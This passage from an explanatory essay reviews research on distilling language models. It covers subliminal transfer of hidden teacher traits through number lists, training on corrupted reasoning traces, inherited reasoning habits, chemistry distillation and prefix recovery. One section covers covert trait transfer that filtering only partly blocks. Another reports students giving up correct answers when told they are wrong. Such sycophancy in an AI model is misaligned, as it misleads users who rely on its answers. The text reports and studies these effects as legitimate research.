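These findings weaken the hope, expressed in the essay, that a fresh student would not inherit the teacher's hidden traits. Filtering also only partly prevents the transfer. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred either ravens or snails. Banning a wide set of features from the numbers cut the transfer to 26% of its original size. In another test, the researchers replaced the activity of the components that write the preference into the numbers with activity from a neutral teacher, which removed about half of the transfer. Students can also pick up related traits, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). Nief and colleagues found that students of wolf-loving teachers often gave the wolverine as their favourite animal.

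### Why a preference is not a skill

The wolf student could write "wolf" before it saw any numbers, and training only made the word more likely. Choosing one animal out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, and the student already has everything else it needs. A student that doesn't know how to multiply or prove a theorem would have to learn the procedure itself. Subliminal learning therefore shows that a teacher's outputs can change a student's behaviour in ways that no one reading them would expect, but it gives little reason to expect number lists to teach mathematics.

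One experiment, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), does involve a skill. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that its training ignores. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Researchers then test the student's ten digit outputs, which have had no training, on real handwriting. Students in this set-up gain some ability to recognise digits. The study tests whether this happens because the spare outputs carry information about digits or because the two networks started with the same weights.

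This network has no LoRA adapters, so LoRA can't fully explain the phenomenon. The result also means the distinction between traits and skills isn't absolute. But the student has its teacher's exact starting weights and receives the numerical value of each spare output, neither of which is available to a company that collects text from a competitor's model.

### Traces with the wrong numbers

In the cases so far, training on a teacher's outputs has either failed to give the student all of the teacher's abilities or given it traits that the outputs did not appear to show. Reasoning traces raise a different problem, because a student can benefit from one without learning the facts or calculations in it.

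Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and then damaged the traces in various ways. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
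| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All thinking steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two thirds of thinking steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All thinking steps deleted, worked solution kept | 49.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the untouched student, but the four scores it gives average 54.2%.)

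Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of each step hardly does. The contrast between wrong numbers and shuffled steps supports this. The smaller differences are less reliable because one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the benchmark average by 0.8 points. Content does matter when enough of it is corrupted, since the student trained on traces whose digits were all random lost nearly all of its ability.

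The student's earlier training explains much of this tolerance. It could already solve 85% of the problems in MATH-500, so it didn't need to learn arithmetic from the traces. It lacked a way to organise a long attempt, with checks and changes of approach, and a trace can demonstrate this even when the sums are wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that smaller models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, also reason better after training on traces that all end in wrong answers. It notes that such traces often still contain valid steps.

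Checking a result blurs the distinction between style and skill, because a student can imitate the habit, but one that really checks will get more answers right. The student trained on traces with two thirds of their steps missing only imitated checking. It used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original student and wrote nine times as much, but its score didn't improve.

The student in the last row comes closest to output-only training, because it learned from complete worked solutions without the thinking before them. It scored 17 points below the student trained on full traces and 5 points below its starting score. As in the matched comparisons, part of the loss probably comes from answering without thinking first, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

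### Inherited habits of reasoning

If structure matters, students might learn more from one teacher than from another that is equally good at mathematics. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and from gpt-oss-120b, an open model by OpenAI, on the same 500,000 or so problems. They kept only traces with correct answers. The table shows students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

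| Student | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on gpt-oss's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

R1's students did worse in every case, although they imitated their teacher more closely. Their training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the other students. R1's traces contain more routine tokens that are easy to predict, which lower the average loss. A low loss is therefore a poor sign of how much ability a student has gained, just as accuracy in predicting professional Go moves was of how well a network played.

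The researchers had another model label the steps in the traces. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued an existing one. The figures for gpt-oss were 22.5% and 74.6%. R1 followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. R1's Qwen3-8B student showed the same pattern on new problems and sometimes returned to ideas it had abandoned.

To test whether the habit caused the lower scores, Li, Xi and colleagues removed the half of R1's traces with the most branching words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the removed half instead gave 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the score to 54.5%, so length wasn't the cause. The filter closed less than half of the gap between this student and the Qwen3-8B trained on gpt-oss's traces, so other differences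 between the teachers must matter too.

This is consistent with the finding that deleting a trace's thinking steps is harmful. Students seem to need some examples of changing approach, but they can also copy a teacher's unproductive detours. A student that sees only the teacher's final solution sees neither the changes of approach nor the detours.

### Chemistry explanations written from the answer

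In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (October 2026) traced a habit from the training text into student models, then tested the students under pressure. They trained the students to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The teacher, Kimi K3, saw each of 40,000 reactions with its recorded product and wrote a short explanation under fixed headings. The students learned to write the explanation and then the product. They never saw the teacher's hidden reasoning, so in effect they learned from reconstructed reasoning.

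| Model | Correct on 5,000 test reactions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untouched | 1.2% |
| After training on the explanations | 31.0% |
| After further training on its own answers | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untouched | 26.3% |
| After training on the explanations | 79.0% |
| Kimi K3 (the teacher), product hidden | 57.4% |

The larger student beat its teacher by more than 20 points, which would be hard to explain if students learned only to sound right. But the margin overstates how much chemistry it learned. The correct products came from the dataset, not from Kimi K3. Training a student on the products alone would show how much the explanations added. The dataset also omits the reagent for nearly all reductions and oxidations. For these reactions, Kimi K3 usually concluded that nothing would happen, while the students had learned what the dataset tends to record. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B finished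 its reasoning within the token limit only 41% of the time but was right in 54% of the cases it finished, so some of its gain came from learning to be brief.

The students' way of reasoning clearly came from the training text. Before training, Qwen3-8B used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every trace. Only 10.6% of the Kimi K3 explanations it was trained on contained such a phrase, and after training only 12.6% of its traces did. Kimi K3 had little need to reconsider, since it already had the product and was instructed to be concise.

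When the 8B student was asked to think for longer, its reasoning grew from 488 to 651 tokens and its accuracy fell by about 1 point. When asked to consider alternatives, it used backtracking phrases more than twice as often, with no clear change in accuracy. So the student could still produce the language of reconsidering, but with no clear benefit.

The researchers also told the student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The table compares this with a neutral request to review the answer and with a fresh attempt at the question.

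| What happened next | Right answers lost: after explanations | Right answers lost: after self-training | Wrong answers fixed: after explanations | Wrong answers fixed: after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral review | 5.7% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| "Your answer is incorrect" | 31.0% | 32.3% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Fresh attempt | 41.8% | 25.1% | 17.2% | 17.4% |

Aneesh and colleagues read this as sycophancy, because the student treats criticism as an instruction to change its answer. Unstable answers may also explain the first-stage result, since fresh attempts lost even more of the right answers than criticism did. It is also reasonable for a student that is wrong about 70% of the time to doubt its answer. The more telling result is that criticism fixed only about a third as many mistakes as a fresh attempt did, because the student gave up its answer without a reliable way to find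 a better one.

The study doesn't establish that distillation caused this weakness. Models that learned in other ways also give in to criticism, and the original 8B model had too few right answers to serve as a comparison. The researchers didn't run these tests on the 27B student, so its robustness is unknown. They also didn't check whether the steps in the students' explanations were sound. *MathShikkha*'s graders checked this for mathematics and found faulty reasoning behind about three in ten right answers. The teacher's text in this study also contained errors. One explanation names the wrong nitrogen atom in a molecule as the one that reacts, although the product it then gives is correct.

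The two students also learned very different amounts from the same text. On reactions that form a ring containing an atom other than carbon, the 8B student got none right after training on the explanations, while the 27B student got 42.7% right.

### Continuing a teacher's solution

A developer could check this before training by giving the student the beginning of a teacher's solution and asking it to finish. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, call this prefix recovery. They took 1,000 correct solutions to school mathematics problems, revealed 25%, 50% or 75% of each one, and had the student write four continuations from each point. The recovery score R is the share of these twelve attempts that reach the right answer:

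R = (1/12) Σ_f Σ_k V(f, k)

Here f is the fraction revealed, k is the attempt number, and V is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. A student that has only learned to sound like its teacher could write a fluent continuation and still score badly.

| Student size | All solutions | Robust solutions | Fragile solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 billion | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

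The researchers divided the solutions into robust and fragile groups by how well the smallest student coped with them. Nearly all of the larger student's advantage came from the fragile group. The robust group had little room to improve, and some narrowing of the gap is to be expected when the groups are based on one student's noisy results. Even so, a correct and complete solution can still contain a step that a particular student can't follow.

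The score doesn't isolate understanding of the teacher's method, because it includes no test without any of the teacher's steps. A student that could solve the problem alone might succeed with any prefix, or even ignore it. Subtracting the student's unaided accuracy would show how much the teacher's steps helped.

Li, Guo and colleagues also trained students on a teacher's full probabilities, using the reversed comparison, which penalises text the teacher gives low probability. On a set of olympiad problems, the smallest student gained 4.3 points, the 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing, and an 8-billion-parameter student lost 1 point. The probabilities may help a small student past a step because they include continuations other than the one in the written solution. Someone who has only a teacher's text can't use this method, but can measure prefix recovery on the visible answers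 to find the steps where the student fails.
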